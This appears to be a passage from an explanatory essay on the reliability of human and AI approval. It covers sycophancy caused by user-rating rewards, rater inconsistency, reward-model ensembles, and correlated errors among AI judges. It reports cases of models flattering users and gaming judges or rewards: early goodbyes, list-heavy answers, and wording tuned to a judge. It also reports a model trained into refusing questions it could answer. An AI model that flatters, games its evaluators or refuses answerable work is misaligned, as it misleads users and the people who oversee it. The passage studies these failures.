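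According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

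OpenAI had also tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and the results of its automatic tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then. It released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

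If most users like being agreed with, adding more of them to the test would probably have given the same favourable result with more confidence. The expert testers' vague unease turned out to be better evidence than the users' approval. They applied a different standard because they knew OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

Users may also fail to notice when a chatbot agrees with them too readily. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and largely failed to notice how sycophancy affected the responses. One participant thought they had done worse with the more sycophantic chatbot because their questions were uninformed.

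But people don't always prefer flattery. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), human raters chose the sycophantic response only about 50% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for AI evaluators. Replacing users with an AI judge could therefore have made the problem worse. The 50% average may also combine raters who like sycophancy with raters who dislike it, so sycophancy may still win approval from some people. Training can exaggerate even a slight preference, as in the earlier example of the rater who liked reassurance. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in the preference data can bias the reward and then change the model's behaviour.

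Clicks can also mislead because they partly reflect when people choose to react. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a model to earn more "love" reactions, and it began to say "bye!" more often and ask about half as many follow-up questions. Users tended to give these reactions at the end of a conversation, so the reward model learned to give goodbyes high scores. This could happen even if no user wanted an early goodbye. The developers had treated the click as a judgement of the last response, but it may have been thanks for the whole conversation.

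*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the same bias for a chatbot in public use, and a second one. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer, so a model predicting thumbs-up favoured long-winded answers over clarifying questions. Before anyone optimized for it, predicted approval ranked successive versions of the chatbot much as the team's main reward model did. After an experiment with direct optimization failed, the team used the prediction only as an extra score for choosing among candidate responses.

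### People who contradict themselves

Users may share an error, but one person's approval can also vary from one occasion to another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then repeated some of the comparisons three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

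A simple model turns this into an error rate for a single choice. Suppose that a person has a stable preference between two responses, and that each choice matches it with probability *p*, independently of the other. Two choices agree if both match the preference or both go against it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

The solution is *p* = 0.8, which means that roughly one choice in five would go against what the same person usually prefers. With so few people and comparisons, *p* could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 0.9. The study also counted a switch to "about the same" as a change, which makes people look a little less consistent than they were.

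The same 68% could arise if people had a firm preference for 36% of the pairs and chose at random for the other 64%, because 0.36 + 0.64 ÷ 2 = 0.68. In that case, we would learn nothing about the responses from most choices. Repeating the question more times would barely help distinguish the two explanations, because a person asked four times would give the same answer every time for 41% of the pairs under the first explanation and 44% under the second.

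Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often rate responses without having any preference to report. In one widely used dataset, one person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another person scored an accurate explanation of a treasure-hunting game's rules once at 89 and once at 15.

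Such examples show that large contradictions occur, but not how often. They come from 44 exact repeats that the researchers selected because the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also report a gap of that size in 136 of 683 pairs with nearly identical prompts, or 20%. But the chatbot's responses were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs. In the other 71, people may have given different scores because the responses differed, which would not be a contradiction. The three-day test is much smaller but gives a better estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

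Rewording can also change a verdict. In a second dataset, about a hundred people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. For three pairs of requests that one of the researchers judged equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Some readers may see real differences between the wordings, but these results suggest that an author can sometimes change an approver's mind with a cosmetic revision.

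Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that raters' inconsistency doesn't simply average out, because the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among different requests on the same theme. Someone who carefully separated mild requests from serious ones would also have looked inconsistent.

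An approver's explanation may not make the approval more reliable, because people can give plausible reasons for a choice they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly swapped in the rejected response on the explanation page. Participants detected only 9% of the swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swapping at some point, so a few may have noticed more than they reported.

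When developers train a reward model on thousands of choices, much of the occasion noise averages out. Wu randomly reversed choices in a training set and had to reverse between a sixth and a third of them to halve the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses. With a single approval, there are no other choices to average over. If one choice in five is wrong and the errors are independent, a person who prefers the original draft has a 67% chance of choosing at least one of five cosmetic revisions over it.

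## How many raters, and how to arrange them

The usual remedy for one rater's taste and occasion noise is to average several raters' scores. A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910 gives the reliability of the result. If a single rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging the scores of k raters leaves the variance they share unchanged and shrinks the rest to 1/k of its size, because the raters' individual tastes and moods partly cancel. If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, four raters give 1.2 ÷ 1.9 = 0.63, and reaching 0.8 takes about ten. The first few raters help most, since a second raises reliability from 0.30 to 0.46, while a tenth raises it only from 0.79 to 0.81.

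The formula assumes that raters judge separately. Panel members who discuss the work first, as at NIH, count for less than their number suggests.

| Works | One rater's reliability | Average of three raters | Raters needed for 0.5 | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH applications that all won funding in the end | 0.08 | 0.20 | 12 | 48 |
| NeurIPS papers, 2021 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 3 | 12 |
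| All NIH applications | 0.34 | 0.61 | 2 | 8 |

The 12 in the first row is Forscher and colleagues' published estimate. They regard a reliability of 0.5 as a reasonable minimum for choosing what to fund. They estimate that a funder would need 17 reviewers to rank applications this reliably on significance scores alone, and 21 for the scores themselves to be equally reliable. Reaching the same reliability for the kinds of words reviewers used in their critiques would take at least 86.

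The first and last rows differ so much mainly because of range restriction. Eight reviewers may be enough to sort everything NIH receives, but it could take dozens to rank the strongest applications, or several drafts of one paper, equally well.

### The error that averaging leaves

Averaging raters' scores makes the result more repeatable but doesn't reduce shared error. In the earlier example of sixteen drafts, quality contributed 0.2 to the variance of a score, shared error 0.1, taste 0.3 and noise 0.4. If four raters score every draft, the variance of their average is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.7 ÷ 4 = 0.475, and the expected gain in quality is 1.77 × 0.2 ÷ √0.475 = 0.51.

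| Raters in the average | Gain they see when choosing | Gain a held-out rater sees | Real gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

Even an unlimited number of raters would gain well under the 0.79 that a judge who saw quality perfectly would gain. The transfer ratio in the last row is 1 because a held-out rater confirms the whole gain of 0.97, but a third of that gain is error that this rater shares with all the other raters.

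Adding raters still helps more than adding readings by the same person. If one approver scored each draft four times, the average would give a real gain of 0.42. More readings could never raise it above 0.46, because averaging one person's scores doesn't remove the effect of that person's taste. Three different raters reach 0.48. Writing more drafts is also a poor substitute for adding raters, since an author with a single rater would need about 120 drafts to match what four raters achieve with sixteen.

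### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried the same remedy on reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, and used all five to score a language model's answers. A larger gold model took the place of people, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In some runs, Coste and colleagues also reversed a quarter of the gold model's choices to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

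They compared three rules. The first takes the mean of the five scores, the second takes the lowest, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

mean − λ × variance

Suppose five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all of them give another answer 2.8. The first answer has the higher mean, 3.0 to 2.8, because one model overrates it. The second answer wins if we compare lowest scores, 2.8 to 2. It also wins under the third rule, 2.8 to 1.0 if λ is 0.5, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 4. If all five models had overrated the first answer equally, none of the rules would have helped.

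Coste and colleagues had the reward models choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. With a quarter of the labels reversed, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious rules did not. All three rules ended well above the average single reward model, by up to about 75% with reversed labels and 30% without. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

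Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained five language models from scratch and, for each of three tasks, made five reward models from each one. Two of the tasks used people's choices as training data. The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on ordinary responses. But when two reward models built from different language models scored the same sixteen responses, their highest-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Reward models built from the same language model overrated each other's highest-scoring responses, so an ensemble of them was less useful.

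In one test, reward models chose summaries from a batch, and a larger reward model compared these with summaries from the original model. The larger model rated the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when five with a common origin did, and 90% when five with different origins did.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained models had learned to write. When a chatbot was trained against the ensemble of different origins, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%. Lists made up only about 8% of answers in the training data, and people had preferred them no more often than they rejected them. Summaries doubled in length, but models trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries with few numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so disagreement among the members did not reveal them.

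Their explanation is that reward models disagree about responses they can't easily distinguish, but can all make the same error on responses far from their training data. The earlier experiment may also have had better results because it reversed labels at random. Random reversals contain no pattern that all five models could learn, whereas people's mistakes often do.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later supported this with a proof that optimizing against an ensemble with a shared bias leads towards the model that best fits that bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average verdict of four language models on answers to school mathematics problems as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising.

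The improvement from an ensemble can also be small in absolute terms. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Selecting by their average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about three percentage points more than using the typical single model. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for 37%. No more elaborate way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average.

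### Two AI graders as the reward

Since averaging alone often adds little, recent work also uses how sure each grader is and how far the graders disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, call their version RaRE. Two AI graders score each answer from 1 to 5 against a checklist. RaRE reads the probability that a grader gives to each of the five scores, calculates the expected score and its variance, and weights the grader by

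1 ÷ (1 + variance)

Suppose the first grader assigns 90% probability to a score of 4 and 10% to a score of 5. Its expected score is 4.1, the variance is 0.09 and the weight is 0.92. The second assigns 50% each to 2 and 4, so its expected score is 3, the variance is 1 and the weight is 0.5. The weighted average is 3.7, compared with a plain average of 3.55.

If the two expected scores differ by more than 1.2 points, RaRE discards both and gives the answer the average reward of its group. Under GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, an average reward doesn't make the model more or less likely to give that answer again.

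Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench.

| Grading during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Worst and best of five single graders | 0.296 and 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average, large disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
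| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, large disagreements dropped (RaRE) | 0.364 |

The plain average of two graders did better than one grader alone and worse than the other. Most of RaRE's advantage came from dropping answers on which the graders disagreed. On a set of difficult science questions with known answers, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single grader scored 0.406, a difference that was not significant.

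GPT-4o-mini was both one of RaRE's graders and the judge for this table. When a model from another developer judged the same answers, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 0.339 to 0.308, while RaRE's fell only from 0.364 to 0.355. RaRE then led the next best model, trained with DeepSeek alone, by 0.023. Adding a second grader therefore seems to have made the model learn less of GPT-4o-mini's preferences.

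The size of the gain is uncertain because the confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test questions but not for chance variation in training, which may matter. In runs with Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping no answers gave 0.314, dropping 2% gave 0.273, and dropping 5% gave 0.330. It is hard to see why dropping 2% should hurt when dropping 5% helps.

The direct cost was modest. Fees for the two graders came to $4.46 for one training run, including $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. Scoring each batch took about two seconds instead of one because the graders worked one after the other. A run with a single larger grader, GPT-4o, cost $18.42 and scored 0.335.

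RaRE also has the less visible drawback of ignoring a grader that is right when the other is wrong. One question asked whether a doctor may overrule a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. The checklist required the answer to be no, but the model answered that overruling the child could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave this answer 4.99 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. RaRE would drop such an answer, so training would not discourage it, whereas using the lower score would. In four later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score in 99.6% of the dropped cases, so most of these disagreements came from a consistent difference in strictness rather than from occasion noise.

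### Why AI raters add less than their number suggests

Two AI raters with different weaknesses can help each other, but the benefit of a larger panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores for ICLR papers correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.74, but its correlation with human scores would be only 0.18. Averaging an unlimited number would raise that correlation to 0.21.

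Two ICLR reviewers' first scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.15 in 2025, so a low correlation with human reviewers doesn't prove that AI reviewers are poor judges. If AI reviewers shared only what human reviewers share, the correlation between the two groups would be about √(0.49 × 0.15) = 0.27. The observed correlation is lower, which suggests that AI reviewers also share preferences that people lack. But the AI scores came from just 60 papers, so chance could explain the difference.

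Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than the scores in AI-written reviews. The comparison isn't quite fair, because about four in five reviews were not AI-written, so the human average usually included more reviews. The wording of the reviews is better evidence that a second AI reviewer adds little. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

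Tests with trusted labels give a clearer picture. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how two sentences are related, such as whether the first implies the second. A hundred people had labelled each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

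k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

However many models with this correlation one adds, the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

Apart from the extra *r*, this is the Spearman–Brown formula with a different correlation. Spearman–Brown uses the correlation between raters' scores, which counts as a sign that they measure something real. Kohli uses the correlation between raters' errors, which makes additional raters less useful.

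The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In two similar tests, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though identifying the best model requires known answers. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the effective number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Models from the same developer made only slightly more similar errors than models from different developers.

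Panels of ten people amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges in these tests. That range is probably somewhat too high, because the same group's majority answer defined what was correct. Many of the questions were also ambiguous, but the nine models still amounted to only 2.7 independent judges on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

Other studies have found similar results. Hossain and colleagues estimate that ten openly available judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two of their judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Kohli reports that it found models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some tests.

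Shared errors can also make a panel reject good work. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small language models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if an AI judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned half a point. With lenient judges, the models learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter, until the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

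One of the models already answered twelve of the training questions about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, correctly. The strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of the other questions about former states' capitals that it had answered correctly before, although it still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

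With a majority vote of five judges, the models lost nearly the same share of these capitals, 85% in one model and 95% in the other. When one judge rejected a right answer to these questions, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Overall accuracy and the share of refusals did not reveal the problem. Models trained with an answer key lost at most 2% of these capitals, so an outside check protected them far better than adding four judges.

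### Averaging, unanimity, rotation and a final look

In the cases so far, several raters have mostly acted together as one approver. Organizers can also require all of them to agree, send each attempt to a new approver, or hold one rater back until the author has finished. These arrangements can be compared using the earlier example of repeated submissions, where half of all works are good and each rater, independently of the others, accepts a good work with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3.

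The table gives the chance that an approved work is good. In the third column, authors make only cosmetic changes and the raters' noise is independent on each attempt. In the fourth, authors learn an approver's taste from the first rejection and satisfy it without improving the work. The last column gives the share of good works still not approved after five attempts with cosmetic changes.

| Arrangement | One attempt | Five attempts, cosmetic changes | Five attempts, taste learned | Good works lost |
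|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 70% | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| Majority of three approvers | 78% | 59% | 50% | 0% |
| Three approvers, all must accept | 93% | 87% | 50% | 12% |
| A new approver for each attempt | 70% | 55% | 55% | 0% |
| One approver, then one look by a held-out rater | 84% | 74% | 70% | 30% |

A majority vote, like averaging, reduces the effect of noise and individual taste. It gives little protection against repeated attempts, and none once authors have learned what all three approvers like.

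Requiring unanimity is much more effective against noise because all three raters have to wrongly approve a bad work. It also rejects two thirds of good works at the first attempt, and those works are lost for good if their authors may not resubmit. In Kohli's data, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, while the majority was wrong on 28% of all questions. If the models had erred independently, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would also have meant discarding about 430 of the 720 questions that the majority got right.

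When raters give scores, using the lowest one is equivalent to requiring unanimity. In the example with sixteen drafts and four raters, this would give a real gain of roughly 0.45, compared with 0.51 for the average, because one mistakenly low score can rule out a good draft. The lowest score is more useful when the main danger is a rater who occasionally gives a very high score to something worthless, as in the reward-model experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it performed worse than the other rules overall.

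Rotating approvers stops authors from exploiting one person's taste. But if any one approver's acceptance is enough, each new approver gives authors another chance, as when they submit a rejected paper to another journal.

Rotation has a different effect when approvers guide a revision by scoring drafts. Suppose an author writes sixteen versions of the current draft in each of four rounds and keeps the one the approver likes best. If the gains from each round add up, quality rises by about 1.4 points whether the approver stays the same or changes every round. With one approver, the final draft scores about 4.2 points higher on a fresh reading by that approver, but only 2.1 points higher when anyone else reads it. With rotation, each new approver's first reading serves as a held-out score, so the organizers learn during the process how much of the gain other people see. Averaging all four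 raters in each round would raise quality by about 2.05 points, but it takes four times as many readings.

Authors have had no chance to learn what the held-out rater in the last row of the table likes, so this rater's judgement is as informative after five rounds as after one. However, the held-out rater doesn't help authors improve their work, and rejects 30% of good works because a single judgement by an ordinary rater is unreliable. Using several held-out raters would reduce these wrongful rejections without exposing any of the raters to earlier drafts.

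All these figures assume that the raters' errors are independent. If the approver and the held-out rater are AI models whose errors correlate at 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models, a first attempt that passes both has a 75% chance of being good instead of 84%. That is only five percentage points higher than if the approver alone had accepted it. A person with the time and knowledge to find mistakes may be a better final judge of work that an AI model has approved than a second model would be.

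### Why a held-out rater wears out

A held-out rater stays independent only while their verdict doesn't influence the work. Suppose that whenever the rater rejects the final version, the author makes cosmetic changes and asks again, up to five times. The rater then eventually accepts 83% of the bad works that reach this stage, just as the first approver did, and the chance that a work with both approvals is good falls from 74% to 59%.

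A held-out rater becomes another approver if the author shows them several finished versions and keeps their favourite, even if the author revises nothing in response. If the versions vary as much as the sixteen drafts did, the rater's favourite of two scores 0.56 points above average, and 0.39 of those points come from the rater's taste and noise. With four versions, these figures rise to 1.03 and 0.72. The three-model panel that scored a medical model every 25 steps of training would also become an approver if developers released the version the panel scored highest.

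Comments reduce a rater's independence faster than scores do, because they tell the author what to change. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* limits how far judges can overrate a chosen answer, and extends those limits to searches that react to earlier scores. However, the limits hold only if, given everything the search has already seen, the judges' errors on each new answer are no larger and no more often in its favour. An author breaks that condition by working out what a judge overrates and supplying more of it.

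Organizers who want to use a held-out rater more than once can reveal less each time, for example by giving only a pass or fail, or by withholding the result until the author has committed to a version. If a work fails and the author revises it, a new held-out rater is safer than the old one. This requires people who haven't seen the work, and a large conference can find them more easily than a student with one supervisor can. Replacing one language model with another is easy, but the new model may make many of the same mistakes.

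## What disagreement statistics show and what they miss

Several statistics can summarise how closely a held-out rater and the approver agree when both have judged the same works. The same verdicts can look like good or poor agreement depending on which statistic a researcher reports.

### Four measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of works on which two raters give the same verdict. The two NeurIPS committees of 2014 agreed on 123 of 166 papers, or 74%. But each committee rejected about three quarters of the papers, so they would often have agreed even if each had picked its rejections at random.

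*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The committees accepted 25.9% and 26.5% of the papers. If each had drawn lots at its own rate, both would have accepted 6.9% of the papers and both would have rejected 54.5%, so they would have agreed on about 61% by chance. They actually agreed on 74.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) ÷ (1 − 0.613) = 0.33, which means the committees achieved a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

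Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories. If the categories have an order, such as "reject", "revise" and "accept", weighted kappa counts a one-step gap as a smaller disagreement than a two-step gap.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings. If two teachers give one essay 6 and 7, another 3 and 5, and a third 8 and 8, the squared differences are 1, 4 and 0, which average 1.67. The average across all pairs of the six scores, regardless of essay, is 7.53, so alpha is 1 − 1.67 ÷ 7.53 = 0.78. Alpha works for categories, ranks and scores, with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which made it convenient for the study with replica NIH panels.

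The *intraclass correlation* suits numerical scores. It is the variance ratio given earlier for reliability, but it has more than one version, because a researcher must decide whether a harsh rater and a generous one who rank works identically are disagreeing. The variances that the NeurIPS chairs estimated for 2014 (1.28 for papers, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for the rest) give

consistency = 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50

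absolute agreement = 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27) = 0.46

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both consistency and absolute agreement, along with an older version that ignores who gave which score. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some raters are harsher than others. For the twelve language models that scored Brazilian essays, consistency is about 0.7 and absolute agreement about 0.6. Consistency is the figure to use for ranking drafts, and absolute agreement is the one for judging whether a draft would meet another rater's fixed threshold.

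A published intraclass correlation may also describe the average of several raters' scores, as in *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Structured Interview of DSM-IV Personality (SIDP-IV)*, a study of psychiatric interviews. If the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 0.8, a single rater's scores have a reliability of only 0.67.

The customary labels for these numbers don't help much. *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals* uses a scale on which a kappa of 0.33 is "fair", while *Validating Automated Sentiment Analysis of Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Patient Texts* uses one on which an intraclass correlation of 0.33 is "poor".

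### When acceptance is rare

Kappa depends on both the raters and how common good work is. Suppose two raters each correctly judge 90% of good work and 90% of bad work, and their errors are independent.

| Good works | Works each rater accepts | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Chance that an accepted work is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 | 90% |
| 20% | 26% | 82% | 62% | 0.53 | 69% |
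| 10% | 18% | 82% | 70% | 0.39 | 50% |
| 5% | 14% | 82% | 76% | 0.25 | 32% |
| 2% | 12% | 82% | 79% | 0.12 | 16% |

The raters behave the same way in every row, but kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.12. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem and have proposed several corrections. The burnout study uses one by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin. With two possible verdicts, it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, which is 0.64 in every row. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports raw agreement and kappa alongside another alternative, Gwet's AC1. This is good practice because the measures can differ widely on the same data. In the 2014 NeurIPS table, raw agreement is 0.74, AC1 is 0.58, Byrt's correction is 0.48 and kappa is 0.33.

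The prevalence problem matters when comparing the skill of raters at two venues. But for someone who sees only an approval, the fall in kappa is a useful warning. When good work is rare, acceptance by an equally accurate rater is much weaker evidence that the work is good, as the last column shows, and Byrt's correction hides this.

Real committees show the same pattern. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that in 2021 two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Raw agreement was 96%, and kappa was 0.11. For the choice of talks and spotlights that year, raw agreement was 94% and kappa was 0.08, though the low kappa may be partly because strong papers are hard to tell apart.

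### Reviewer correlations at three venues

Hatzel and colleagues compare their figure for reviewer agreement at ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by language-processing conferences, with published figures for ICLR and NeurIPS. NeurIPS reviewers appear at first to agree about four times as well as ICLR reviewers.

| Venue | Correlation | Scores compared | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, random sample | 0.14 | Single reviewers, before authors replied | 60 |
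| ICLR 2026, all papers | 0.18 | Single reviewers, before authors replied | 19,490 |
| ACL Rolling Review | 0.26 | Single reviewers | 984, many with only one review |
| – accepted papers | 0.21 | Single reviewers | About two thirds of the 984 |
| – rejected papers | 0.41 | Single reviewers | 26 with several reviews |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 0.55 | Averages of two committees, corrected for harshness | 166 |

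Most of the gap comes from averaging. Each NeurIPS committee had at least three reviewers, and if two averages of three reviewers correlate at 0.55, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a correlation of 0.29 between single reviewers. Without the correction for harshness, it would be about 0.26. The correction can't be the main explanation, because the committees' uncorrected averages in 2021 correlated at 0.575. The 2014 experiment was also small, and its standard error of 0.065 means the correlation between single reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.41.

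ICLR's agreement figures would probably be higher if they used scores given after discussion, because discussion makes reviewers of the same paper agree more. Baumann and colleagues' "human" figure for all ICLR papers also includes the 21% of reviews that a detector classified as AI-written. These reviews could have raised or lowered that figure.

The ACL Rolling Review data cover only papers whose authors and reviewers agreed to share them, and rejected papers had an average of 1.1 reviews each. Hatzel and colleagues take the higher correlation for rejected papers (0.41, against 0.21 for accepted ones) to mean that reviewers agree more on poor papers. That would fit the experience of NeurIPS and NIH, but the 0.41 is based on 26 papers, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.69. Since few rejected papers had a second review, the overall correlation of 0.26 mostly describes accepted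 papers, whose narrow range of quality lowers it.

After these adjustments, the correlation between single reviewers is roughly 0.2 to 0.3 at all three venues. The remaining differences are too small, and the samples too different, to rank the venues.

### What the figures leave out

None of these statistics distinguishes agreement about quality from shared error. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* gives the example of two committees that accept papers based on their number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but not correct.

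Raters can even agree well within each of two groups while the groups hardly agree with each other. On 24 NeurIPS papers in 2021, each committee was unanimous but the two committees reached opposite decisions. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) examined 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. Both groups' average ratings were reliable. An AI judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, but with the crowdworkers' at only 0.03 to 0.07. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the AI judge did. Each group evidently had its own standard, and we can't tell from reliability which standard is closer to quality.

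Even near-perfect agreement doesn't make comparisons safe. Suppose an AI judge is flawless except that it scores one system's answers 0.3 standard deviations too high. Its scores would still correlate at about 0.99 with the true ones. But if two equally good systems gave 100 answers each, the judge's scores would show a statistically significant difference more often than not. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports tests in which, for most measures of agreement on rating scales, such false findings were most frequent in the range usually called almost perfect. The rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. Adding judges who share the bias makes the false result look even more certain. Hossain and colleagues found that ignoring shared errors would have falsely indicated a clear winner in up to 28% of their comparisons.

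Researchers also usually measure agreement on outputs that no one has optimized. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a small test in which a language model wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts. A cheap AI judge's scores correlated with a stronger judge's at 0.70 across all the answers, but at only 0.29 among answers to the same prompt. The higher figure mostly reflects some prompts getting better answers than others, which doesn't help in choosing among drafts of one answer. The cheap judge also gave many tied scores, and choosing by its scores captured only 2% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought.

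Revision can lower agreement further by favouring whatever the judge overrates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated loop that raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% largely by imitating wording the judge favoured, although nothing had pointed it to this weakness. The developers also tuned another judge's instructions against ten examples, and its good agreement on those ten did not carry over to human judgement in general. An agreement figure can therefore also result from repeated attempts.

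A single approval gives no disagreement statistic, since there is no other verdict to compare it with. If a held-out rater also judges the final versions, the share *q* that the rater accepts is informative, but kappa is not. When the loop always runs until the approver accepts, the approver has accepted every final version. Observed agreement and chance agreement therefore both equal *q*, so kappa is zero whether the held-out rater accepts 10% of the works or 90%.

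Anyone who wants others to be able to weigh an approval should record how it came about, including the number of attempts (counting discarded drafts), the feedback the author received, and what the author changed in response. In the earlier example, whether passing only at the fifth attempt was a good or bad sign depended on whether the author had made repairs or cosmetic changes.

The record should also include scores for the first and last versions from someone who took no part in the revisions and doesn't know which version is which. If a supervisor's score for a chapter rises from 5 to 8 and an outside reader's rises from 5 to 6, the transfer ratio is the outside reader's gain divided by the supervisor's, or a third. Either reader may misjudge a single chapter, but the average over many chapters would show how much of the rise in the supervisor's approval other people share.

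### What one verdict means

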